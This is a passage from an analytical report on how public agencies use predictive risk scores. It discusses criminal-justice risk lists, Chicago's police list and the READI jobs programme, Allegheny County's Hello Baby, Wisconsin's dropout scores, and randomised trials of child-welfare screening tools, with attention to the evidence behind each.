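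In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) use the same distinction to argue more broadly that criminal justice agencies should study which interventions lower risk instead of competing to predict it more accurately. A factor can predict crime without causing it. In an example they take from Prins and Reich, heavy policing of an area leads to more rearrests and more hostility towards the police. Hostility then predicts rearrest, so an agency might pay for therapy to reduce the hostility. The therapy would not reduce rearrests, because the policing that caused them would continue. Causes that nearly everyone in the data shares, such as poverty, can also drop out of a risk model, since they do not distinguish one defendant from another.

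Barabas and colleagues propose using machine learning to identify possible causes and then testing responses in randomised trials. They cite a trial in Philadelphia in which light community supervision of low-risk offenders reduced new crime more than intensive supervision did. They also cite a Florida study that compared similar released defendants and found that electronic monitoring reduced new crime in every demographic group, but least among violent offenders, whom courts would presumably most want to monitor.

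Such evidence is scarce. Barabas and colleagues cite a large survey which found that only 16% of evaluated interventions in American criminal justice had gone through a randomised experiment. Some critics object to withholding help from a control group, and Barabas and colleagues answer that medicine faced the same objection and developed rules for ethical trials. Their case is strongest where nobody knows what works, and weaker where an authority has a proven programme with too few places, because someone must then decide who gets them. Showing that people like Aisha gain more than people like Tom also takes a larger and far more expensive trial than measuring the average effect.

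Even if a council knew exactly how much the programme would help each person, it would still face a moral choice. Tom will probably fall behind with or without the programme. The council might still put him first because he is the worse off, as Liu and colleagues allow, but it should know that doing so prevents fewer cases of arrears.

### Support as the default

Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, argues that American criminal courts should normally respond to high risk with support. She distinguishes risk from blame, writing that "a victim of circumstances may be as risky as a ruthless manipulator." Blame, a moral judgement about something a person chose to do, can justify punishment. But risk is a factual estimate of what may happen, and in her view no factual estimate can justify punishment on its own.

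According to Mayson, a risk estimate can justify only the response that does the most good for the least harm, counting the harm of the response itself. She finds little evidence that coercion passes that test. Detention stops people committing crimes outside while it lasts, but it is costly and may make them more likely to offend later. The evidence for GPS monitoring is weak. Because the risk of arrest is concentrated among disadvantaged people, coercion also adds to the conditions that produced the risk. Under many bail and sentencing laws, judges are already supposed to use the least restrictive measure that will work, and an offer of help is less restrictive than electronic monitoring or detention.

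She anticipates the reply that this would excuse all crime, since disadvantage contributes to crime as well as to risk. She answers that punishing a past offence serves purposes, such as expressing condemnation, that managing a risk does not. She concedes to those who find her proposal naive that restraint could replace support when someone poses an acute threat to an identifiable person or group.

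Mayson also expects a supportive response to do more for racial equality than adjusting the scores would. Equalising false positive rates might require a court to call white defendants high-risk at a 15% chance of rearrest and black defendants only at 25%. A white defendant and a black defendant with the same 20% chance would then get different labels. Mayson would keep the estimates as accurate as possible and change the response to them, so that a group with more flags would receive more help. She uses the insight behind the punitive branch of the fairness tree as a reason for choosing the response.

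Mayson's main example is a court in Pennsylvania's eastern federal district that accepts people leaving prison with a medium to high risk of violent reoffending. Judges ask participants what they need, and a team helps with housing, work, old traffic fines and suspended licences. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were rearrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8% of similar people who did not take part. The comparison was not randomised, however, and people who join the programme may already be more determined to stay out of trouble. Mayson discloses that she once volunteered there. She also notes that the court can still sanction participants who break its conditions.

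Her evidence thus does more to cast doubt on coercion than to show that support works. The cut-off formula supplies part of the missing argument for support. Even an authority that does not know how much good either response would do knows that a needless offer of counselling does less harm than a needless month in jail. It therefore has a reason to start with support, but not to keep paying for support that trials show to be useless.

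### What sanctions can do that support cannot

The argument for sanctions is strongest when an authority has proved wrongdoing. Suppose a claimant deliberately hides a second job. A model's flag may have prompted the inquiry, but the penalty depends on the payslips and on what the claimant knew, so it would be equally justified if a neighbour had reported the claimant. Mayson accepts punishment of this kind, and also allows that risk may help a judge choose among the sentences an offender deserves.

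Deterrence also depends on tying the sanction to conduct. A known fine for hiding earnings gives people a reason to declare them, but a penalty for having a high score gives them much less reason to do anything, especially when the score reflects their age or past record, which they cannot change. Penalising people on predictions may even weaken deterrence, because honest claimants learn that they can be penalised anyway.

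Letting people keep money they obtained by cheating is also unfair to those who declared their earnings and received less as a result. Recovering the overpayment corrects part of that unfairness. An additional penalty is easier to defend when the person acted deliberately than when they misread a form.

The same concern applies to support. A Northfield tenant who skipped meals to pay the rent has a low score and gets no grant, while a neighbour who paid late may get a high score and a grant. If tenants learn that late payments lead to grants, some may pay late. The council would need evidence to know whether many would. The concern matters more for cash than for debt advice, because few people would go into arrears to get advice. The council could reduce the problem by also accepting applications from tenants who have struggled but kept up with their rent.

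Courts sometimes impose sanctions to prevent harm rather than to punish or respond to proven wrongdoing, as when they detain defendants before trial or remove children from their parents. Mayson's distinction between risk and blame does not rule these measures out, because nobody claims that the defendant or the child deserves them. Instead, the harm must be grave, the evidence must concern this person, and nothing milder should be likely to work. A court might reasonably find that a man who has just threatened to kill his former partner meets all of these conditions, but a high risk score alone does not meet any of them.

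### When help becomes a burden

Saleiro and colleagues reason that offering help to someone who turns out not to need it "will not hurt them". That is often true of cash, but less true of a programme with conditions. Northfield's committee may well have regarded Maria's interview as support, but it cost her half a day's wages and left her with a repayment plan she could break.

These harms belong in C. In the worked example, a grant had a benefit of 4 and a harm of 1, which gave a cut-off of 20%. If the grant came with home visits, a file that debt collectors could read, and a penalty for missed appointments, the committee might put the harm at 4. The cut-off would rise to 4/8, or 50%, and a score of 40% would no longer justify the response. These conditions might also lower B, since people who fear the visits are less likely to accept help.

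Mayson describes how agencies can neglect support when they combine it with enforcement. Under "focused deterrence", police identify the small number of people most likely to be involved in violence, offer them social services, and threaten them with heavier punishment for even minor offences. In practice, she writes, "the carrot tends to get lost". She attributes this partly to staff who are not trained as social workers and to a culture that divides people into good and bad. Risk lists in Chicago and elsewhere have had this problem.

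The objection does not defeat the case for support, but it limits which programmes count as support. The clearest sign is how a programme treats people who refuse it. If people can refuse without penalty and the caseworker's notes are not shared with police, landlords or fraud investigators, the remaining harm is mostly stigma and a little lost time. If a refusal is recorded as a sign of higher risk, the programme is closer to scrutiny, and an auditor should count its false positives as well as its missed cases.

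Stigma is harder to remove, because people who receive the offer learn that officials have listed them as likely to fail. One remedy is to help whole places instead of selected people. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) summarises a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues, in which choosing individuals works better than choosing whole units, such as neighbourhoods or schools, only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high. If need is concentrated in a few places, an authority can fund those places and avoid scoring anyone. Some of the money will go to residents who are comfortably off, which is a drawback when funds are tight.

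### Ranking people when funds are short

Another objection is that a careful ranking of the needy can distract from how little there is to give them. In one project that Saleiro and colleagues describe, a large American city wanted to offer preventive help to 150 people out of about 400,000 who had repeated contact with the criminal justice system. Of the 150 people the model ranked highest, 73% returned to the system within six months, compared with 43% for the city's existing method and 4.4% for a random choice. At the 4.4% rate, about 17,600 of the 400,000 would return in that time, so even a perfect model with 150 places would reach fewer than 1% of them.

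The audit of that model also found that 5.6% of the African Americans it left out later returned, compared with 3.5% of the white people. Saleiro and colleagues treat this as a bias in the model. But the programme had only 150 places, so those percentages are almost the same as each group's overall rate of return, and any choice of 150 people would have produced nearly the same gap. Only a much larger programme, or a change in whatever causes the difference, could have narrowed it.

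In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) ask when an agency should improve its predictive model and when it should instead pay to reach more people. They measure success by the share of the worst-off that the agency finds. They compare a small increase in the percentage of the population the agency can reach with an equally small increase in the percentage of the variation in outcomes that the predictive model explains. In their mathematical analysis, reaching more people helps at least as much as better prediction whenever the predictive model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation and the agency cannot yet reach as many people as are in need. Better prediction helps more when the agency has almost no ability to predict or already predicts almost perfectly.

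A model tested on records of 274,515 German jobseekers explained 15% of the variation in how long they stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions of this kind. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year. An agency that used the model to select a tenth of jobseekers would have found 28% of these long-term cases, and one that selected a quarter would have found 56%. Finding three-quarters of them would have meant selecting about 40% of all jobseekers. A much simpler model that fits on one sheet of paper found only slightly fewer long-term cases.

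The comparison leaves out cost. An agency should expand capacity only if the extra people found justify the cost of the extra places relative to that of a better model, and each agency has to use its own prices. The measure also counts people found, not people helped, so reaching a hundred tenants like Tom would count in full. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that a false positive does no harm. An agency that followed their advice to reach more people when investigating fraud would produce more false positives, the errors that matter most for sanctions.

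Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, look at those who miss out. They compare strict ranking, where an agency serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, with a weighted system that gives every category a share. Their example uses shelter data from a large North American city and assumes that families rank above single adults for permanent housing and that only 5% of people in shelters will get it. Refugee claimants are more likely than others to be in families, so under strict ranking 5.5% of them would be housed, compared with 4.4% of everyone else, a 26% higher chance. If families got 70% of the homes and single adults 30%, the advantage would fall to 13%.

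A gap of about one percentage point looks minor to a housing department, but a single man in a shelter may reasonably care more about the ratio. Moon and Guha prove that under strict ranking this ratio can grow without limit as resources shrink, and they warn against using efficiency as a reason to cut budgets. If families need housing more urgently, the gap follows from a priority many people would defend, so the result does not show that strict ranking is unfair. The 70/30 split is also arbitrary, as Moon and Guha say.

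Ranking does not cause the shortage, and without it the places would go to whoever applied first or knew whom to ask. The objection does apply to authorities that report how accurately they chose but not how many people they turned away. The cut-off formula can be used to count those people. At Northfield, 210 households score above 20%, the cut-off above which a grant does more good than harm, and 100 receive one. The other 110 are the council's unmet need, and publishing that number each year would give residents a better basis for arguing about the budget than the model's accuracy does.

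## What happened when risk lists led to policing, to support, or to no set response?

Northfield's committee could weigh a grant against an eviction because it knew what each would do to a tenant. Some authorities list high-risk people before deciding what to do about them, while others design a response first and use the list to find people for it. Researchers have evaluated American programmes of both kinds: a police list in Chicago, a job programme in the same city, an offer of help to new parents in Allegheny County, and a set of dropout scores for schools in Wisconsin. The police list and the dropout scores are no longer in use.

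### A police list without instructions

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders the Strategic Subjects List, which named 426 people it considered at very high risk of gun violence. The Illinois Institute of Technology had built a model from arrest records to rank them. For each person, the model counted how many people arrested with them had later become homicide victims, and how many homicide victims had been arrested with one of their co-arrestees. A police unit then edited the list using its own intelligence, so some high scorers did not appear on it.

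The model estimated a person's risk of dying by homicide, not whether that person would shoot anyone, but the department classed everyone on the list as a person of interest. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, report that headquarters gave commanders no specific guidance on what to do next, but expected them to tailor a response to each person, preferably using the department's existing gang-violence programmes, and to account for their work at regular management meetings.

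The three researchers, from the research organisation RAND, observed 48 presentations at those meetings. Nobody mentioned the list in 68.8% of them, and in another 12.5% someone acknowledged it and moved on. In the rest, senior officers gave some advice, including finding ways to detain listed people for long periods instead of arresting them for minor offences. The researchers saw no sign that anyone followed up.

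They also interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts. Seven districts sent officers to find the people on the list, ten told officers to make contact if they happened to notice them, and five did some of both. Only one district had a formal preventive programme, in which the commander and someone from a charity visited people to warn them of their risk. The programme covered less than 5% of the list, and for nearly everyone else the response was more contact with the police.

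To find out whether this made a difference, Saunders and colleagues needed similar people who were not on the list. The department would not choose names at random, but its selection method still left comparable people off the list. Each district was supposed to list its 20 highest scorers, so someone in a quiet district could be listed with a lower score than someone left off in a violent one. The researchers started with 17,754 people who had arrest records and at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, arrests, police contacts and risk score. After weighting, this group had an effective sample size of about 273. Its risk scores were still somewhat lower than the listed people's, and the researchers adjusted for the difference.

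Over the following year, people on the list were as likely as the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. Homicides across the city fell by about four a month when the list was introduced, but the decline had already begun. When the researchers tested each of the previous six months as the start date instead, they found a slightly larger fall each time.

One of the five outcomes tested did differ between the groups. Police were 2.88 times as likely to arrest a listed person for a shooting as someone in the matched group. This figure rests on nine people from the list and five from the matched group, and with five outcomes tested, the true figure could be much smaller. The list might have provoked violence, but Saunders and colleagues think it more likely helped police make arrests. The department told them that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting.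 Extra police contact did not explain the arrests, which fits that account. Another possible explanation is that the police unit, when it edited the list, picked people whom officers already suspected of violence. Those people might have faced more arrests without any list, and matching on recorded facts could not correct for that.

If the department's account is right, officers used a ranking of likely victims as a list of suspects. The ranking was also of little use for protecting people, since only three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims over the next year were on it. Listed people faced a much higher risk of homicide than residents without a criminal record (0.7% over the year compared with 0.003%), but homicide is so rare that any short list would miss most victims.

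The Chicago Police Department replied in a press release, *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). It pointed out that the researchers had not tested the model's accuracy, and that they had studied version 1 when the department was already using version 5, which it said was more than three times as accurate. The newer version gave more weight to a person's own recent history, such as gunshot injuries and weapons arrests. The department also described its "Custom Notifications", home visits in which police, community members and service workers tell a person that he is likely to be shot or end up in prison, and that help is available. By 2016 every district used them. The department accepted that the evaluation had not shown that the visits worked in their first few months.

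The reply is fair about the model but less convincing about the visits. Only one district made visits during the pilot, so the evaluation hardly tested them, and their spread to other districts is not evidence that they reduce violence. The police retired the risk scores in November 2019, according to Chicago's inspector general.

### A job and therapy in the same city

In 2017 the anti-poverty charity Heartland Alliance and its partners started the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI Chicago), a programme for men at high risk of gun violence. Private donors largely paid for it. Participants were given up to 18 months of paid work, such as cleaning parks, for as much as 29.5 hours a week. On three mornings a week they attended cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question the thoughts that lead them to act, and earned $25 for each session. Outreach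 workers helped with problems such as housing, court cases and disputes with other groups.

The programme found men in three ways. An algorithm used police records to identify those most likely to be arrested for a violent gun crime, or become a victim of one, within 18 months. Outreach workers nominated men they knew in five violent neighbourhoods. A smaller group came from jail or parole. Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, randomly assigned 2,456 of these men to be offered a place or to a control group that could seek help elsewhere.

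Men identified through each of the three routes were in real danger. Over the next 20 months, police recorded 11 shooting and homicide victimisations for every 100 men in the control group, 52 times the rate for an average Chicagoan. Despite widespread distrust of organised programmes, 55% of the men offered a place started the programme.

READI had no detectable effect on the main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance. This was an index that averaged three kinds of involvement in serious violence over the 20 months. Among participants, the index fell by 0.049 standard deviations, which is very small relative to the normal variation between men. The p-value was 0.26, meaning that a programme with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about 26% of the time.

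The three parts of the index moved in different directions.

| Measure | Change among participants | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | 65% lower (2.2 fewer per 100 men) | 0.13 |
| Shooting and homicide victimisations | 12% lower (1.3 fewer per 100 men) | 0.8 |
| Arrests for other serious violence | 11% higher (0.6 more per 100 men) | 0.7 |

The correction is necessary because testing three outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will look impressive by chance. Without it, the fall in shooting arrests had a p-value of 0.05, which many researchers would have called significant. Bhatt and colleagues had planned to combine the two kinds of arrest, but separated them after seeing how many of the men were involved in shootings. They disclose the change, and their correction allows for the extra test, but the most encouraging figure in the table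 still comes from this unplanned split.

The estimate of 2.2 fewer arrests per 100 men is also based on few events. About 675 men took part, so the difference is roughly 15 arrests. Arrests are a poor measure of shootings because in 2016 Chicago police made an arrest in only 5% of non-fatal shootings and 26% of homicides. The pandemic ended recruitment before the trial reached its target of 3,000 men and interrupted the work for many who had already joined.

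### Outreach workers and the algorithm

The results depended on who had referred the men. Among participants nominated by outreach workers, the main index fell by 0.13 standard deviations (corrected p = 0.03). Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% (corrected p = 0.03), and their victimisations fell by 43% (corrected p = 0.08, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). Bhatt and colleagues found no clear effect on the men chosen by the algorithm. Outreach workers could not find many of these men, and only 37% started the programme, compared with 78% of outreach referrals. Because so few started and the estimates for them are less precise, the result does not show that the programme failed them.

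The algorithm predicted an average 14% risk of involvement in gun violence for the men it selected, compared with 9% for those nominated by outreach workers. But among men who did not receive an offer, the two groups were later involved at about the same rate. The outreach workers evidently knew things about their nominees that were not in police records, such as current disputes. They also tended to leave out men they thought were not ready to take part.

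The improvement was concentrated among outreach referrals whom the algorithm also placed in the upper half of predicted risk. Outreach referrals with lower scores showed almost no change. Neither did high scorers whom the algorithm alone had selected, so high risk alone did not indicate who would improve. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the two methods work better together, but they could not establish why, and they call this part of the analysis exploratory.

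Bhatt and colleagues also assigned each crime a dollar cost to society. On that basis, READI saved between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant. They put the cost of running it at about $52,000 per participant and treated wages as a transfer, not a loss to society. The benefit-cost ratio was between 4:1 and 18:1.

The range comes from two ways of estimating the cost of crime. The lower estimate counts only crimes in police records and assigns a lower cost to each. The higher one assumes that many more crimes occurred for each arrest and assigns them higher costs. Both savings were statistically significant, and the researchers had planned the calculation in advance. A city that must act without certainty could reasonably give this calculation more weight than the main index, which in some respects counts a shooting and a robbery arrest equally despite their very different costs. But shootings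 and homicides cost so much that the result depends heavily on the same small number of events.

### Hello Baby and its limits on the use of scores

READI used police records, but the police did not run it. In Allegheny County, the Department of Human Services both offers help to new parents and investigates child neglect, so it had to write rules to keep the two apart. Its Hello Baby programme, fully launched in September 2020, is open to every family with a newborn. The county uses a predictive model to set how much help it offers.

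The lowest tier provides information, a telephone line and a texting service. Families with moderate needs get a visit from a neighbourhood family centre. The highest tier, called Priority, is for roughly the 5% of families with the highest scores. Until the child turns three, a social worker and a "family engagement specialist" offer these families help such as nappies, transport to a doctor, eviction prevention or addiction treatment. Doctors and community groups can also refer families, and parents can ask for help themselves.

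The model uses birth records and data on child protection, homelessness and the justice system to estimate the chance that a court will order a child's removal from home. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions*, the 5% of newborns with the highest scores include 54% of the children whom courts later remove, and 20% of that group are removed. At those rates, the model would flag about 50 of every 1,000 newborns. Courts would later remove about 10 of them, along with eight or nine children the model had not flagged. The other 40 flags would be false positives, but a flag leads only to an offer that parents can decline.

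Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, defend this kind of targeting on practical grounds. Simple eligibility rules for home-visiting programmes select many families in which maltreatment is unlikely, so an agency must serve a large number of families both to prevent a single case and to find out whether the service works.

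Reaching the selected families took several years and more staff. *Hello Baby* (Lery and Benatar, 2026), a study of how the county carried out the programme, found that staff had contacted 79% of Priority families by 2023. Of the families they reached, 41% enrolled, and 36% of those enrolled used further services, mostly case management and help with basic needs. So roughly 12 in every 100 Priority families used the further services.

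### A fall in investigations but not in placements

Two research organisations, Chapin Hall and the Urban Institute, evaluated the programme in 2025. *Hello Baby* (Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou, 2026) reports Chapin Hall's findings on outcomes. The researchers compared children born after the launch with children born in the county before it, allowing for trends over time. They found fewer investigations and fewer substantiated cases (those in which investigators concluded that maltreatment had occurred), but no change in foster care placements.

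Unlike the early figures from Los Angeles, their comparison does not depend on which parents accept help. Allegheny County's *Hello Baby* (2024), a presentation by the evaluators, describes a plan to include every child born after the launch, whether or not the family took part. But a before-and-after design cannot separate the programme's effect from the effects of other changes. The programme began six months into the pandemic, when doctors, relatives and neighbours may have seen less of families with babies and so had fewer chances to report them. The county was also expanding other services. Huhr and colleagues are confident that the fall is meaningful, but they say the improvement would have to last to support a stronger claim about its cause.

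A randomised trial would have given a clearer answer. In a federal grant application, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) said that it would use one to measure the programme's impact. It later said that the evaluation method would have to balance rigour against its duty to serve as many families as its funding allowed. That concern is reasonable if a trial means turning families away. However, the programme took about two years to spread across the county, so the county could have randomised the order in which areas joined. This would have created a comparison group without reducing the number of places.

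The county has since claimed more for Hello Baby than the evaluators found. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) lists the programme first among the initiatives to which the county attributes recent progress in reducing placements. The plan correctly describes the evaluation's findings on investigations but omits the finding on placements. The model used to select families for the programme predicts removal from home, and there is so far no evidence that the programme has changed that outcome, although removals are rare enough that a modest fall could have gone undetected.

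### Objections to scoring parents

Before the launch, the county asked two academics to review the plan's ethics. Daro (2019), in *Hello Baby Ethical Review*, described child safety, healthy development and parental autonomy as values that often compete. Michael Veale of University College London asked the county to promise to use the scores only to offer voluntary help and never to start an investigation, and the county agreed. Child-protection staff have no access to the scores, and organisations that deliver the services receive only a list of eligible families. The county also says that declining help will not count against a family.

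Veale also wanted the promise to be binding. In *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020), the county's Department of Human Services answered that a local task force on public algorithms would examine the matter. In its guide for parents, the department says it "commits to this recommendation". Neither document creates a legal prohibition, so a future director could presumably change the rule.

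The separation is incomplete in practice. A child-protection worker who learns that a family is in the programme may guess that it had a high score. The county acknowledges this but notes that families can also join through other routes. Home-visiting staff must by law report any maltreatment they see, and the county says in its guide that taking part could "possibly" make a report more likely. The county expected about 40% of families eligible for the Priority tier to be already involved with child protection when the baby was born. Such parents may find it hard to refuse an offer from the department that is also making decisions about their children, even if the rules allow them to.

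Veale warned more generally that collecting extra data on these families could expose them to disproportionate surveillance. The county called this a valid concern and said it was considering remedies, but added that the evidence suggested any effect was trivial. Investigations later fell, which is mildly reassuring, but a countywide fall could hide a rise among the families staff visited.

Consent is another weak point. The county sends parents a postcard after the birth and scores the family unless they opt out within two weeks. Parents with a newborn may not read the card. Asking them to opt in would respect their choice better but would probably miss many of the isolated families the county most wants to help.

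Official statements also conflict on whether the scores are kept. The guide for parents says that the county will not keep the information "on file either electronically or in hard copy". The reply to the reviewers says that an analytics database will hold the scores permanently for research and checking. Keeping them makes sense, since nobody could audit the model otherwise, but parents should know this before the deadline for opting out.

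### Dropout scores with no set response

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System let schools make nearly every choice about how to respond to its predictions. From 2012 the state's Department of Public Instruction calculated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 facts about the pupil, the school and the district. It posted the scores on a website for schools. Counsellors mainly used them to sort pupils who were about to start high school. The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first but did not require it.

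Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied the records of more than 200,000 pupils from 2013 to 2021. The predictions sorted pupils well by their chance of graduating on time. About 97% of those labelled low-risk did so, compared with 70% of those labelled high-risk and about 90% of pupils statewide.

To estimate whether the label helped pupils, researchers compared those whose scores fell just above and just below the cutoff for the high-risk category. These pupils are nearly identical apart from the label, so a gap in their graduation rates should reflect how schools responded to it. The high-risk label appeared to raise graduation by 5 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12. The result was no clearer among schools that regularly used the system.

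This method measures the effect of the label only near the cut-off. It cannot show whether the system helped pupils at much higher risk, or whether having scores at all changed what schools did for everyone. It also cannot show whether a weak result means that counsellors did nothing new or that they tried things that did not work. Perdomo and colleagues suspect that schools lacked the guidance and money to act, but say that confirming this would take closer study of teachers.

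Stronger evidence from elsewhere is only slightly more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigned about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states to adopt an early-warning system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but the researchers found no effect on other outcomes, including suspensions and low grades. Many of the schools had struggled to put the system into practice.

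### Helping schools instead of selecting pupils

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. The state's districts are so segregated by income and race that, once a pupil's school and district are known, test scores, absences and other personal details improve predictions of dropout only slightly. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues calculate that directing help to pupils in high-risk environments would raise graduation at least as much as choosing pupils by their individual scores.

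The calculation assumes that the help works about equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. That is plausible for smaller classes or more counsellors, but less so for a service aimed at one problem, such as illness or a family crisis, because the school would have to know which pupils had that problem. A struggling pupil in a prosperous district could also get no help. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the result to places with very different patterns of segregation, such as New York City.

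Where the finding does hold, it makes the response easier to design. A legislator told that a pupil has a 70% chance of graduating does not know what to pay for. If five schools have very low graduation rates, the legislator can ask what those schools lack. The Markup (2023), an American news organisation, quoted Perdomo calling this "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

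The state withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to school districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction called the decision a pause while it explored tools that would meet schools' current needs. In a notice on *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the department tells districts to keep using local data to guide dropout prevention.

### Whether support did better than policing

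Neither of the two Chicago programmes produced a detectable change in its main outcome, and READI's more hopeful results came from secondary measures and one group of participants, so the results do not show that support worked better than policing. The programmes also worked with different people several years apart. The first police model used only two facts about each person, while READI combined a newer algorithm with local knowledge. READI spent about $52,000 on each participant, whereas most police districts only told officers to make contact. If READI did reduce shootings, the reason could have been the job, the therapy, the outreach workers, the better choice of men, or the money.

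Comparing Hello Baby with Wisconsin's scores is even harder, because Hello Baby offered visits and practical help to parents of babies, while Wisconsin's scores gave schools information about teenagers. The evidence also differs in strength. Only READI used random assignment, and Wisconsin's comparison at the cut-off is more reliable than comparing a county with its own past.

The four cases do support a narrower conclusion, that a disappointing result is more useful when the response was settled in advance. In Chicago, officers without instructions mostly did what police already do, contacting people and looking for suspects. Saunders and colleagues could not tell whether the idea behind the list was wrong or nobody had properly tried it, and Perdomo and colleagues faced the same difficulty in Wisconsin. READI and Hello Baby had defined what they were offering, so researchers could count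 how many people received it. With that information, an authority can tell whether it needs to change the service or reach more people.

None of the four compared support with policing for the same people. A city that already pays for both could do so by randomly assigning people on one list to a police visit, an offer of work, or neither. It should mainly count shooting victims rather than arrests, because a police visit can make an arrest more likely. Chicago would suit such a trial because Illinois law requires health workers to report gunshot injuries to the police.

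## How much do officials let a score change their decisions?

In Chicago and Wisconsin, researchers could not tell how much the scores had changed what police and counsellors did. The evidence from child protection is better, because three American counties have let researchers randomise whether staff saw a score when handling a report of maltreatment. One county also recorded its staff discussing the reports. Together with older studies of judges, these trials suggest that officials seldom reverse a decision because of a numerical score. But a score can change which facts they discuss before deciding, and a label or a default seems to influence them more than a number does.

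### Fewer injuries without more investigations

The most informative trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties (Grimon and Mills 2026, *Better Together?*). Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which referrals to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could look up a risk score. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals.

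Like Allegheny's tool, this one predicted removal from home and gave scores from 1 to 20. It used the family's history but not the new allegation. The team heard the allegation read aloud, looked up the score if one was available, and then talked until everyone agreed. Nobody had to consult the score, but teams did so in at least 73% of cases. Families who were reported again kept their original assignment, so the comparison families stayed unscored throughout.

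Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records, which are a better test than the agency's own counts because agency staff do not write them. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 for every 100 children, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). This result is not conclusive, because the researchers had registered the six measures in advance but not the way of combining them. It is encouraging, though, because all six moved in the right direction and other ways of combining them gave similar results. The researchers found no clear change in later referrals or removals, but the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

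The improvement came from teams choosing different children to investigate. They investigated about 30% of referrals with or without the tool. The chance of an investigation at each score was also nearly the same in both groups, so teams with the tool did not investigate high scorers more often. Investigators found existing injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not. Among children who were not investigated, hospital records later showed somewhat less harm when the team had seen a score.

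The teams' notes may help explain how this happened. With a score available, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words that separate new events from old ones, such as "prior" and "current". Almost all the benefit came from complicated referrals, such as those whose notes contained a question mark or the word "unclear". Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool quickly summarised years of records, which left teams more attention for the new allegation. They cannot rule out that opening the tool merely reminded teams to think about family history, in which case a simple prompt might have worked as well.

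The evidence on race is weaker. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores, but when they had the tool, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

Grimon and Mills also asked whether a default like Allegheny's would have done better. Among children who scored 20 and were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams had no score, but only 0.1 above when they had one. A default to investigate might therefore have caught endangered children whom teams without scores missed, but would have added little once teams could see the score. They then simulated letting the algorithm make every decision, under assumptions that favoured it. Children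 would have fared no better than with teams using the tool, and the agency would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families.

### Supervisors who acted on high scores

In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, officials followed the scores more closely. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo randomised 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (2026). For some referrals, the supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny received a score along with the usual case records. When they did, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care or receive services, and little changed for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

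The drop in later reports is a good sign, but it is less independent of the placements than hospital visits are. A child in foster care no longer lives with the reported parents, so the placements themselves could explain part of the drop. Placement is also one of the most serious steps an agency can take. To judge whether the extra placements were worth it, one would also want to know how the children did in care.

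### Two changed decisions in Douglas County

Transcripts from Douglas County, Colorado, reflect much less well on a similar tool. The county randomly gave some screening teams access to scores and videotaped their meetings. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed 41 meetings covering 207 referrals, only some of which came with a score. Teams spent about 12 minutes on a referral. They went through the family's history, read the new report and discussed it. Teams with access to the score opened it only after reaching a first view.

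A high score changed the final decision twice. In one case, a team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a worker urged colleagues to reconsider because nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had declined to open a new case on an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a worker messaged the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a combined investigation.

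Otherwise the score made little visible difference. When it matched the team's view, someone remarked that it made sense and they moved on. Workers dismissed scores in the middle of the range, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a score differed from their view, they usually found a reason to discount it. One worker said "I'm gonna stick with 8" after the team had guessed 8 for a referral that scored 15.

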